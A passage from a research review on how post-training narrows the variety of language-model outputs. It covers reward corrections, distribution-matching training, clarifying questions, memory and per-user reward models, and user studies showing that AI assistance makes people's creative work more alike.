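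r̄(y) = r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Substituting this expression for r̄(y) into π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good answer. In the earlier page-layout example, the conventional layout had a reference probability of 0.90 and the equally good unusual one 0.01. At β = 0.1, the unusual layout would receive a bonus of 0.1 × ln 90, or 0.45. Someone who wanted it would then see it in about half of attempts instead of once in 91.

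In the test where a model had to output 1 or 2 at random, many runs with the new reward learned to produce both about equally often instead of settling on one. Results were weaker on open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user queries. Before training, it gave 4.01 distinct answers per prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to between 3.88 and 3.96, and MARA raised it to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of KL penalty. The smaller gain is well within the margin of error. Average embedding distance fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193, no better than with ordinary training. A reward model not used in training rated both MARA versions higher in quality than the ordinary ones.

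GX-Chen and colleagues describe these results as more diversity with no loss in quality, as the theory predicts. But the theory concerns exact texts. If a model makes every good text equally likely, an idea with a thousand good wordings still appears a thousand times as often as an idea with one. Their drug-design experiments are consistent with this. In one task, the method found 6,834 high-scoring molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the usual algorithm, but the molecules were no more varied by two measures of chemical structure. The new reward also does not depend on quality above the threshold, so an answer that barely passes becomes as likely as the best one.

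*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, another correction to the reward, for problems with several outcomes of similar quality.

### Training on distributions instead of best answers

Another approach is to train the model to match a range of answers rather than pick the best one. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 90 tasks in which variation is normal, such as one person's survey answers, poems in a given form, or draws from a random distribution. Each training example has a description of the task followed by several outputs from the same source, in random order. The model learns to predict each output in turn.

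One method is supervised fine-tuning on examples that show the model how much answers vary. For the first output, the model has only the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that would fit it. For later outputs, it can also use the ones it has already seen, for example to work out what a particular person tends to say.

Sorensen and colleagues tested three base models, each developer's instruction-tuned version, and their own Spectrum-Tuned versions on data sources they had kept out of training. The three Gemma models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey with similar accuracy, at 40.4% to 42.6%, but ordinary instruction tuning had left the model nearly certain of one answer even when that answer was wrong. On a geometric average, the instruction-tuned model gave the person's actual answer a probability of under 2%, compared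 with 22% for the base model and 26% after Spectrum Tuning.

Spectrum Tuning lowered the prediction loss relative to the base model in 14 of the 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but it raised accuracy significantly in only 3 and lowered it in 2. The researchers also report that their models often produce a wider range of valid outputs. However, the method doesn't produce a chat assistant. It starts from a base model and uses no chat-style training data, so a developer would still have to combine it with ordinary post-training, which may undo some of the gain.

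In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) took the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, already trained as an assistant, and trained it further on the shares of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. On questions it had not seen, the distance between its answers and the public's fell from about 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best single temperature for all the questions, without any further training, reduced the distance to 0.17. Training on one topic nearly always improved the match on others, especially where opinions are related, as with politics and trust in institutions.

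Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, with answers from 100 respondents. After training, the model still misplaced about 67% of its probability on new questions, compared with 74% before. For 20% of these questions, it gave no answer that matched any respondent's, down from about 30%.

As a side effect of training, the model trained on surveys became less accurate on a test of general knowledge, while the *Family Feud* model became more accurate. But the *Family Feud* model also cut off about a third of its short stories, and its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline, presumably because it had learned to give answers of a few words. It had mostly told one type of joke before training and told more types afterwards, so a diversity score could have made the damage look like an improvement. A larger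 model might not break in this way, but the case shows why studies of variety also have to check the quality of the outputs.

### Does training have to change?

Karouzos and colleagues argue that it does, because in Olmo 3 the composition of the training data determined where variety disappeared, and making the models answer without reasoning did not bring it back. But this test has the same weakness as the min-p test, because reasoning is only one of many things a user or company can change after training. The results for verbalized sampling show that a different prompt can recover much of the variety that ordinary prompts miss. Karouzos and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's stories remained logically distinct after post-training even though their embeddings became much closer, which also suggests that alternatives survive.

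Prompting can't restore all the lost variety. With verbalized sampling, Tülu's poems were still about a third less varied than the base model's, and no prompt can draw out what a model never learned. Prompts also help only if someone uses them, though companies can add them behind the scenes, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Anthropic's advice to have Claude propose several visual directions works in a similar way. But writing five answers to show one takes more compute each time, while better training is done once.

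The evidence supports the claim that training is a better place than prompting to set the default, but not the stronger claim that only training can restore variety. It comes mostly from small open models, and the largest model in any of these training trials had 70 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparison of the best prompts with the best training methods on the same frontier model.

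### How much variety a task needs

All of these methods can also add unwanted variety. Suppose, for example, that DARLING scores eight answers, of which seven give Paris as the capital of France, with a quality of 1.0, and one gives Lyon, with a quality of 0.2. Each correct answer differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 1/7, or 0.14. The wrong answer differs from all the others, so its reward stays at 0.2. A reward model that gave wrong answers no credit would avoid this, but reward models for general requests are rarely so strict.

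Jain and colleagues therefore argue that developers should define useful variety separately for each type of task. They warn that a general method can add differences that don't matter for the task or vary answers that should stay the same. Their own sampling method, which takes the type of task into account, increased variety where sameness is a fault and kept answers alike where sameness is desirable. This approach seems clearly right in principle, though it requires the system to recognise the type of task.

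Knowing the type of task still doesn't tell a model what a particular person wants. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for the first shop to check for a leather wallet, adding that one suggestion is enough and reasons aren't needed. The 70-billion-parameter model originally answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, its answers were more varied but followed the request less closely. It suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a long list of the reasons the user had said weren't needed.

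Most of these trials measured how much the answers to one prompt differed and how a judge rated them, but a method can do well on both measures without giving a particular user the right answer. Rusia and colleagues listed 51 reasonable layouts for one screen in a clinic's software. If the clinic's administrator has one of them in mind, a model that shows five of the 51 at random will include it about 10% of the time. To do better, the model needs information about the administrator.

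## Trials of fitting outputs to the individual user

Asking the clinic's administrator is the simplest way for a model to find out which layout they want. It can also draw on what the administrator said or did in earlier sessions, or show them a few pairs of designs and learn a reward function for that person from their choices. Researchers have tried all of these methods, though often with language models simulating the users.

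### Asking the user

Chat models seldom ask what a user means. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that preference data discourage such questions. Raters usually compare possible next replies, and a complete answer that guesses the user's meaning looks more useful than a question that hasn't helped yet. Their method judges a question by the answer it leads to. The model writes several clarifying questions and a direct answer. A simulated user for each possible meaning replies to each question, and the model then answers that user. The question or direct answer that gets the most users the answer they wanted becomes the preferred response in DPO training. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

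They tested the method on 1,960 questions people had typed into Google. About 60% were ambiguous, with 3.7 valid answers on average. The table gives F1 scores for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds.

| What the model does | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
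| Always asks, after SFT | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, tuned with an ordinary reward model | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, tuned on outcomes | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Decides whether to ask, tuned on outcomes | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Tuning on outcomes added five points to SFT, while an ordinary reward model added nothing. However, the gain over answering directly was almost as large for clear questions (11.7 points) as for ambiguous ones (12.5). GPT-4 played the user and had access to the correct answer, so its replies could contain hints, even though the researchers discarded any that stated the answer. Real users who don't know the answer can't give such hints, so they would probably benefit less.

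Deciding when to ask was harder than asking. The model in the last row asked about 57% of the time. Choosing at random between the direct model and the best always-asking model, while asking equally often, would have scored slightly higher, at about 31. In a separate test with Llama 2, the model's decisions agreed 53.7% of the time with human labels of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random decisions.

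Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a turn or more. Each continuation then receives the score

R = success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

The score has three parts. The first measures how well the final document, program or solution meets the simulated user's goal, the second penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and the third is a judge model's rating of engagement. A reply's reward is its average score over the continuations of the conversation, so a question can receive a high reward if it leads to a better result later.

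The paper reports an 18.5% relative improvement in task performance for Llama-3.1-8B. On programming problems, the pass rate rose from 9.3% to 11.0% when the researchers merely told the model to ask questions, and to 13.0% after DPO training.

Wu and colleagues also ran a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Of those who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. They also finished 10.4% faster than people using the original model and 15.6% faster than people using the instructed one, so the instruction alone made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over".

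CollabLLM still asked needless questions after training. On a set of questions from another field, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. If one request in ten were ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about five useful questions and 25 needless ones per hundred requests.

### When a question is worth asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, treat the choice between asking and acting as a calculation. Let b be the model's belief about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected usefulness of the best output given that belief. If the user gives answer a to question q, the belief becomes b_a. The value of the question is

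VoI(q) = Σ p(a|q) · V(b_a) − V(b)

The model sends the user the highest-value question if its value exceeds c, the penalty for bothering the user. Otherwise, it acts on the information it already has.

In the earlier example, 60% of users want design A and 40% want design B. If the right design is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, choosing A immediately is worth 0.6 on average. Asking "A or B?" first raises this to 1, so the question is worth 0.4. If 95% wanted A, the question would be worth only 0.05. If asking itself subtracts 0.1, the model should ask in the first case and guess in the second. But if the right output were worth 10, as it might be for a medical diagnosis, the question in the 95% case would be worth 0.5 and the model should ask. A model that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat both 95% cases the same way.

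Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities, imagine the user's possible answers and update its beliefs after each one. They tested the method on guessing games, diagnoses, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and burden per question. They describe it as tuning-free, but someone still has to set the burden of a question on the same scale as the usefulness of the output. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that this burden depends on what else the person has to do. If several agents share one person's attention, a question about one task can delay help with another.

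The calculation also depends on the model's estimate of how much users differ. In this example, a model tuned at β = 0.1 gives design A about 98% of the time. If it also estimated that 98% of users want A, it would value the question at 0.02 instead of 0.4 and never ask. A model's stated estimates need not match its output probabilities, but a collapsed model may well underestimate how much it has to learn from the user.

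Questions may have another drawback, which the formula leaves out. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an assistant's plans for decisions such as choosing a flat. Those who first answered two questions were more satisfied, but when a plan broke a stated requirement, they accepted it unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 39% for those asked nothing. Acceptance of correct plans rose by a similar amount, from 61% to 76%. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the plans followed the preferences people had just given. But the questions were not about the broken requirements, and people were more likely to accept a flawed plan if the flaw was in a part they had answered a question about.

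### Remembering what the user said

Users soon tire of answering the same questions every week. An alternative is to put a profile or past conversations in the prompt. LaMP, an early benchmark for this approach, had seven narrow tasks. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) lists personalised film tags and headlines among them. Later benchmarks test open-ended conversation.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, which contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, separated by unrelated conversation. Each preference is expressed in three ways. For example, a user might mention disliking jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose requests for which a generic answer would probably go against the preference, so a model that ignores the preference nearly always fails. The table shows how often three models followed a stated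 preference when asked for restaurant recommendations.

| Model | 10 turns later | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns later | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder was one sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences, without repeating them. After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could evidently still find the preference but did not use it unless reminded. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, presumably because they could no longer find the preference. Even then, o1-preview's failures did not come from losing the preference.

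These models date from 2024, so their scores may not apply to current models. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) uses a similar reminder with newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scores awareness of a preference separately from alignment with it, since a model can mention that a user dislikes jazz and still recommend a jazz club.

People's preferences also change, and people often reveal their preferences without stating them. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark with more than 180 simulated histories in which events change the preferences of 20 invented people. A model has to work out which preferences still hold.

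The best recent evidence comes from *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 54 models on data from real people. Forty-two participants logged their meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days. Each also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the models had to predict the answers. With the full log, the best model got 55.0% right. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%, and always choosing the most popular answer would presumably do better. When the models also had a description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers, the best score was 73.2%.

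Even 55% may be too optimistic, because about half of the events in each log are synthetic. The researchers wrote these events to fill gaps and planted clues to some of the survey answers in them. Removing the clues lowered accuracy by three to six points in the condition with the most information. However, a month of meals and shopping is unlikely to determine all 100 answers, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

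Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that behaviour is much more informative than a description of the person. This seems plausible, but the order of their tests favours that conclusion. They gave the models the behaviour log first and added the description afterwards, so the description could only help by adding information that wasn't already in the log.

### Using too much of what the model remembers

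A model that remembers a user's preferences also has to ignore them when they are irrelevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested this with requests that models should have answered without using what they had stored about the user. In the simplest version, people judged this correctly 86% of the time and models only 6% to 38% of the time. When one user wanted a present for a cat, the model's suggestions reflected the user's liking for lively reunions. When models had to pick from a set of options, the more capable ones were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

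If a stored preference matters for one request in ten, a model that ignores it in 38% of the requests where it doesn't matter would misuse it in about 56 of every 100 requests. The model would probably misuse it less often on everyday requests than on those in the test, but the preference would still do more harm than good unless each misuse did little harm.

This seems to contradict PrefEval, where models ignored preferences they should have used. The results may differ because PrefEval placed the preference within a long conversation, whereas memory systems retrieve stored facts and add them to the prompt. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that such systems retrieve memories even when they are irrelevant to the request, and that models then pay them disproportionate attention. Models judge relevance poorly in both settings. A standing instruction to follow the user's preferences, which helped so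 much in PrefEval, could make models use irrelevant preferences more often.

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test for this problem with a benchmark based on more than a million interactions with social media posts. For example, the tests penalise a hotel recommendation that mentions a user's interest in facial surgery, and answers that keep returning to the same hobby. They found that adding a memory system can increase such behaviour in one model and reduce it in another.

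The benchmark's 200 users are composites, though. To protect privacy, each user's history in the source dataset is sampled from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then adds a name, a career and a way of writing. The overall mix of likes and skipped posts is realistic, but blending people's histories may remove the peculiarities that make personalisation difficult.

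People may also disagree about how much personalisation is too much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore asks users to judge responses that use their memories in different ways and learns from those judgments instead of applying one rule to everyone.

### Learning a reward for each user

Many people can't describe what they like but can recognise it. Personal reward models therefore learn from one user's choices between outputs, and score each output by how well it suits that user instead of the majority.

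Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a method, called VPL, that needs no information about the user except a few choices:

1. The user chooses between two responses in each of several pairs.
2. A network called an encoder turns these choices into a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z, which represents the user's tastes.
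3. The reward model takes z as an extra input, so the same response can score well for one user and badly for another.

The numbers in z have no meaning in advance. The encoder and the reward model learn together, from many users' choices, by maximising

E[log σ(r(y₁,z) − r(y₂,z))] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

Here the user preferred response y₁ to y₂, and z is drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The first term is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reward for each z. The second keeps q close to a standard distribution p(z), which limits how much the encoder can infer from a few choices.

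A few choices can be enough to identify a user's type. In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. If everyone chooses in line with their type 90% of the time, each choice for B multiplies the odds that a user belongs to the B group by nine. The probability rises from 40% before any choices to 86% after one choice for B and 99.8% after three. If people followed their type only 60% of the time, three choices for B would raise it to just 69%. Real people have more than two types of taste and are not always consistent, so identifying their preferences takes more choices.

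Poddar and colleagues tested language reward models with simulated users who each cared about one quality. Each user answered two to eight questions from a fixed survey. With two types of user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for an ordinary reward model. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed pairs of answers on which all the users agreed, so a method that ignored the user could hardly do better than chance.

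VPL can also choose to ask about the pairs that would reveal the most about the user. In a simulated robot task, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions. The language experiments only tested how well the reward model predicted choices, so they don't show whether a language model trained on those rewards would write anything different.

Comparisons show the order of a user's preferences better than their scale, and Poddar and colleagues found that VPL's rewards had very different scales for different values of z. The formula for preference tuning depends only on r/β, so a user whose rewards happened to be ten times larger would get much less varied outputs than someone with the same tastes. In their robot experiments, Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data.

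### From simulated users to real ones

In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) put the user's choices into the prompt and trained the language model to produce what that user would prefer. In an optional step, the model first describes the user based on those choices, then uses the description when answering. The researchers used Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters and more than a million synthetic preferences. In a task about writing reviews, increasing the number of choices per user from four to eight raised the win rate against the original model only slightly, from 78.4% to 80.4%.

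They also tested general questions with 1,500 simulated users. FSPO beat the original model 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% with the written description. They then recruited 50 real people to judge answers to 11 questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained by SFT on varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time.

This is evidence that training on simulated users can help real ones, but it may not measure personalisation. In the simulated test, a model trained with the same kind of preference tuning, but apparently without access to the user's choices, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. Much of FSPO's advantage could therefore come from answers that nearly everyone prefers. The human study did not include that model. A simple control would be to test whether people prefer FSPO answers written for them over FSPO answers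 written for someone else.

Newer methods give a better idea of how many choices a real user has to make before a model can predict their preferences. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicted choices in a personalised version of data from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Accuracy was 59.8% with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. On PRISM, accuracy was 65.3%, rising to 67.5% when the method drew on 50 user prototypes. These results beat the 50% expected from guessing, but any reward model that recognises when one answer is simply better would also do so, even without information about the user.

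Three choices are not always enough, and researchers differ widely in how much input they expect from a user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also ran tests on real people's choices, taken from PRISM and a set of Reddit summaries. For the summaries, it gave the model 50 comparisons from each new user and described that amount as limited. Few users of a design tool would compare 50 pairs of pages before getting one they can use.

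*PerSPL* (2026) tries to reduce this effort by adding responses that nobody has judged. The reward model predicts which of them a user would prefer, then trains on both its predictions and the user's real choices. This could make good use of little data, but if the model misinterprets a user's first few choices, it may reinforce its mistake.

Many tests still rely on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) used the same two-type and four-type datasets that Poddar and colleagues introduced two years earlier. The test used new prompts but no new types of user. A third dataset simulated people by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. These simulated users are perfectly consistent and can disagree only about what the reward models already measure. A real person may dislike a page for a reason that none of the ten models measures.

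### Learning a visual taste

Pictures and pages are often hard to describe in words. A user can instead choose between images or supply a reference image, or a developer can fine-tune the model on several examples.

A choice between two images provides at most one bit of information, as Singh and colleagues point out for text, so eight choices can distinguish no more than 256 kinds of user. A single reference image contains far more information, including colours, composition and lighting, but it doesn't show which of these the user cares about. Someone who supplies a photograph of a red chair might want the chair, the red or the soft light. Several images with the same light and different subjects would show that they want the light. Fine-tuning on those images would also change the model itself, although with very few examples the model might learn an accidental feature, such as a shared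 background.

Choices and ratings can only favour outputs that the model already produces. A Bangladeshi user could have rated many of DALL·E 3's attempts at a boti without getting a proper one, whereas pictures of real ones might have helped.

Choices between designs may be enough to personalize interfaces, because most of the components are familiar. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) asks a new user to compare a few pairs of designs that an algorithm selects. It then uses the answers to weight earlier users by how well their tastes match the new user's. To predict which of two new designs the user will prefer, it finds similar pairs that the earlier users judged and takes a weighted vote. If three earlier users have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first preferred the design on the left, the prediction is 70% for the left.

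This method needs little data because it treats each newcomer as a mixture of people whose tastes are already on record. It should therefore work worst for someone whose taste nobody in the group shares. It also ranks designs without making them more varied, so if all the candidates have the same layout, it can only pick the user's favourite version of that layout.

### Guessing from a thin profile

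When a profile contains little more than age or nationality, a model has to rely on what is common among such people. The training data for FSPO illustrate how this can lead to stereotypes. Singh and colleagues built their simulated users starting from age, gender and location, and had a language model propose several viewpoints for each question. They suggest that a video might suit a younger person who wants to learn to cook, while a recipe book or a class might suit an older one.

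Such guesses can be right on average and still fail many people. Suppose that 70% of younger users and 40% of older users want a video, the rest want a book, and the two groups are equally large. Without a profile, the best single answer is a video, which satisfies 55% of users. If the model knows each user's age, it can give younger users a video and older users a book, which satisfies 65%. The other 35% still get the wrong format because they differ from most people in their age group, and the model now follows the majority of each group instead of the majority of all users.

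Asking the user directly, or looking at a few of their past choices, would work better here. Singh and colleagues partly avoid the problem because FSPO is given a user's choices but not their age. They also filled gaps in the simulated users' descriptions by picking a preference at random and recording it, so that two users of the same age could differ. Even so, if most of the older users in the training data preferred books, a model that inferred someone's age from their other choices could still apply the stereotype.

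### Personal content in a default style

A model can also adapt the content of an answer while keeping everything else the same. It might suggest hikes to one traveller and museums to another, but describe both trips with the same headings, cheerful tone and closing offer of help. Both travellers might well prefer their own plan to a generic one, so a win rate would not reveal this sameness.

*CoReflect* (2026) rated how well models adapt to users over a conversation and found that most leading models adjusted their style about equally well. They differed more in how well they responded to needs that the user had not stated or that changed along the way. But these ratings measure whether each conversation suits its user, not how much outputs differ between users. *PersonaMem-v3*, by Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, comes closer to measuring that difference by checking whether text written on a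 user's behalf sounds like that user, down to sentence structure and directness. However, GPT-5.5 generated the benchmark's writing voices, so a good match may only show that a model can imitate another model's version of how a person writes.

The distinction between responsiveness and per-prompt diversity suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give a model the same request with each of two users' profiles, run it several times per profile, and compare the average distance between outputs for different users with the average distance between outputs for the same user. If the two distances were equal, the profiles would have made no measurable difference. Researchers would also need the users' own judgments, because outputs can differ without fitting either user.

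Training a personal reward does not by itself remove the default style, because the reward can only select among outputs the model generates. Singh and colleagues encountered this problem when preparing their training data, which needed varied answers so that simulated users could express different preferences about them. Ten answers from Llama 3.2 to the same question had an average similarity of 0.94 at a temperature of 1.0. Asking for different viewpoints reduced this to 0.78, and using several models as well reduced it to 0.71.

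## Studies of people who use these systems

A model's defaults affect finished work only if people accept them. Someone who asks for a story idea can change it, borrow one detail or ignore it. Experiments with users show that much of the sameness disappears by the time the work is finished, but usually not all of it.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in Britain write eight-sentence adventure stories for young readers. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered AI ideas. Access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and ratings of usefulness, which covered whether a publisher might want the story, by 9.0%.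 Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points among writers offered one GPT-4 idea and 0.72 points among those offered five. Each increase was about a tenth of the range of scores among people who wrote without GPT-4's ideas. The study's design may have increased the effect, because writers could not tell GPT-4 what they wanted. Everyone with the same topic sent the same one-sentence prompt, so the ideas could differ only as much as GPT-4's responses to that prompt varied.

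*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned on human feedback. The researchers hired 38 writers, who produced 300 short essays on topics such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone and one with each model. When the writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text.

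The main points of essays on the same topic overlapped by an average of 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model contributed about a third of the text, so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain the difference. InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's. The sentences people wrote themselves repeated phrases no more than when they wrote alone.

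This fits the evidence that post-training reduces variety, and shows that the loss can carry over to users' work. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI built this version of InstructGPT on a newer base model than the GPT-3 in the experiment.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with AI. They found a small narrowing effect on average, which was stronger when the task restricted the subject than in very open tests of creativity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of AI-assisted outputs are more like the rest of their group than the average unassisted output is.

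### Ideas and wording can narrow separately

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone, a second saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and a third wrote their own metaphors, for which GPT-4o then suggested explanations.

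People who saw AI metaphors wrote metaphors that were more alike than those of people who worked alone. The metaphors' average similarity to the centre of their group was about 0.41 for people who worked alone and 0.036 higher for people who saw AI metaphors. For people who used AI only for explanations, the increase was 0.007, which could easily be due to chance.

Dong and Yakura conclude that people can keep their ideas diverse if AI only refines them. But the participants who used AI this way finished each metaphor before they saw any suggestions for it, so the result mainly shows that help with one metaphor did not make later ones more alike. When the researchers compared the metaphors and explanations together, this group's texts were more alike than those of people who worked alone, by 0.046. The increase for the group that saw AI metaphors was 0.028, and the difference between the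 two increases could be due to chance.

Non-native speakers of English wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when both worked alone. With AI ideas, the gap shrank from 0.024 to 0.006. This change was not itself statistically significant, although Dong and Yakura say that AI ideas erased the non-native speakers' advantage.

The researchers also asked three models to write as each participant, based on a profile that included age, first language, education and politics. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only about 75% as diverse as the people who worked alone. Having the models write in the participants' first languages and then translate increased the diversity, but not to the level of those people. Detailed profiles evidently don't make a model's writing as varied as that of the people they describe, which is a problem for personalisation methods that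 rely on profiles.

People in the experiments above had little control over how they used the model. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let participants ask the model for whatever they liked. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, half of them with GPT-5 mini. In another, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera, with or without AI. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

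When story writers were rewarded for originality, the model's first full drafts had an average similarity of 0.39. The finished stories averaged 0.26, compared with 0.22 for stories people wrote without AI, so editing and further requests to the model removed about three-quarters of the extra similarity. The wording became about as varied as in unassisted stories, but their embeddings were still more similar, probably because plots and styles remained more alike. Participants had five minutes to plan their stories before they could use the model, which may have helped them keep some of their own ideas.

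Most people kept either a lot of the model's text or very little. Those who kept little wrote stories about as varied as those by people without AI, though they may have started with stronger ideas of their own. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more. Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied, but still less varied than pitches by people working alone. The effect on stories was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

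*Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports an experiment in which essays by people with a chatbot were no less varied than essays by people without one. Their dispersion was 0.187 to 0.188, compared with 0.179 without a chatbot and 0.065 for essays written entirely by AI. However, among the participants' essays, those written with an ordinary chatbot were closest to the AI essays along the main direction in which the texts varied. A group can move towards a model's style without becoming less varied if its members use the model to different extents, because those who rely on it move away from those who don't.

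The effects may outlast the use of AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), answers to one task on the second day had an average similarity of 0.48 among people using ChatGPT and 0.39 in a control group. On day 30, when nobody used it, the scores were 0.39 and 0.33, so about two-thirds of the gap remained. Padmakumar and He saw no such effect on people's own sentences, but their writers used a model for only about 15 minutes per essay, while those in the 2024 study used ChatGPT for five days.

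### Why each user can be satisfied

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how diversity changes as more people use the same model. Let x be the share of people who use it. Then the average difference between two people's work is

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_HH + 2x(1 − x) · D_HA + x² · D_AA

Here D_HH is the average difference between two people who work alone, D_AA is the average difference between two people who use the model, and D_HA is the average difference between a person who works alone and one who uses the model. The number in front of each term is the chance of picking that kind of pair.

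If D_HH and D_HA are both 1 and D_AA is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 − x²/2, because diversity falls only in pairs where both people use the model.

| Share who use the model | Diversity of the collection | A user's average difference from others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.595 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The first tenth of the population to adopt the model lowers diversity by 0.005, and the last tenth lowers it by 0.095, but the model improves each user's work by the same amount whenever they start. Each user sees a better draft, while their effect on the collection's diversity is too small to notice and falls mostly on other people. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

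Users may not notice that their own work has improved. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes each user as experiencing AI as a boost to their creativity, but in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers given AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than other writers rated theirs. Readers did see an improvement, though they read only six stories each. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, even people who relied heavily on AI drafts reported a sense of ownership and satisfaction.

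Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of working with the model Qwen3-235B. Participants wrote stories from three given words or proposed explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing from the sky one by one. Diversity fell most when the researchers assumed that people would copy the model's answer. It fell less when people edited the model's draft or wrote a draft for the model to finish. Copying also produced the highest-rated answers for the least effort, which gives people a reason to use the model in the way that most reduces diversity.

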